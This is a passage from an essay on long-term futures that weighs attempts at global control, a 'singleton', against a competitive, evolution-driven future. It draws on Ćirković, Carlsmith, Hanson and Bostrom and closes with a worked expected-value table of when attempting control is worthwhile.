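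Ćirković makes the moral objection most forcefully in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Torres had argued that colonists would grow so different from one another that they would fight endlessly. Ćirković replies that the same reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth. He argues that attempts to impose uniformity caused the worst atrocities in history, including the Holocaust and Stalin's purges, and he suspects that every realistic singleton might be repugnant for the same reason. This history is a good argument against forcing everyone to live alike. It is a weaker argument against a singleton that forbids only a few acts and uses taxes for the rest, though governments have often widened narrow powers.

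Control may also fail. Assadi observes that people who believe competition shapes history more than decisions do should doubt that their own good decisions can stop it. He thinks agreements among many parties may be more promising than a world government, partly because failed attempts at them would be less likely to leave a single tyrant in charge.

### How bad a world shaped by competition would be

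How much is worth giving up for control depends on how bad the alternative is. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one that nobody chose, so it need not be terrible. Evolution produced people and most of the things they value. But he sees no reason to expect that what spreads best will always be best. If the best possible future is many times better than a fairly good one, even a pleasant world shaped by competition could be an enormous loss.

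Intelligence is the human trait most likely to survive. Carlsmith argues that locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems faster than their rivals. He accepted that something mindless could also spread, since viruses kill people. When someone in his audience suggested that a superintelligence might release a blight in each galaxy it reached, Carlsmith replied that locusts would probably need intelligence eventually if they faced clever opponents. This suggests intelligence would last as long as the fighting did, and might disappear after one side won.

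Consciousness might survive too, if it comes with self-modelling. Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure, which would have to come with getting what one wants. He is also unconvinced that beauty is the same as fitness for a purpose, since he finds gazelles beautiful but sees little beauty in missiles or factories.

Cooperation has a better chance, because groups whose members trust one another can defeat groups without that trust. Even power-maximisers have good reason to keep their word to partners they expect to meet again. But this gives nobody a reason to be kind to those who cannot help or hurt them, and Carlsmith lists concern for the weak among the values that people fear competition will erode.

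A competitive world might at least be varied. A universe full of paperclips seems bleak partly because it is the same everywhere, but Carlsmith suggests that endless competition could produce something like an ecosystem, in which many kinds of agent keep adapting to each other. He compares it to nature today, which some people admire and others find horrifying because wild animals suffer.

Hanson is more hopeful about humanity's successors. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania writes that Hanson expects artificial life to take over the Earth eventually, but to have something in common with people at least for a while. Hanania describes these successors as "deformed and misshapen descendants" rather than complete aliens. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy of uploaded human minds that work most of the time for little more than they need to keep running.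 He thinks most of them would still find their lives worth living. Caplan and the blogger Scott Alexander have replied to the book, and Assadi cites the exchange as a sign of how divided futurists are about such a world.

Bostrom's mindless outsourcers scenario shows why starting with copies of human minds may not be enough. Such minds keep human feelings only while those feelings are useful or too hard to remove. Hanson's uploads might therefore live well for a time but could still lead to a world with no conscious beings.

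Ćirković doubts that selection will keep working this way. He argues that aggression comes from biological evolution, and that minds able to copy themselves freely would abandon it. He also thinks pointless goals would die out, since an agent that wanted to build spaceships would easily defeat one that wanted to make paperclips. The second argument conflicts with the first because it relies on the same selection he expects to end. A universe full of spaceships would also not necessarily be better than one full of paperclips.

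A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a well-chosen future is worth 100 and a future shaped by competition is worth less. An attempt at global control either succeeds, which gives 100, or fails and leaves a lasting tyranny. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above these levels:

| Value of the competitive future | If tyranny is worth 0 | If tyranny is worth −100 |
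|---|---|---|
| **10** | 10% | 55% |
| **40** | 40% | 70% |
| **80** | 80% | 90% |

The last row matches Greenblatt's guess that unrestricted locusts would reduce the future's value by about a fifth. Someone who accepts that guess should want very reliable institutions before supporting a singleton, while someone who expects competition to remove all consciousness should accept far worse odds.

The table also assumes that competition will certainly prevail if nobody tries to control it. Suppose instead that the world has an even chance of reaching a future worth 100 without global control, perhaps because defence turns out to be strong. If the competitive future is worth 40, forgoing control is worth 70 on average. Even if a tyranny would be worth 0, an attempt at control now needs a 70% chance of success to be worth making, instead of 40%.
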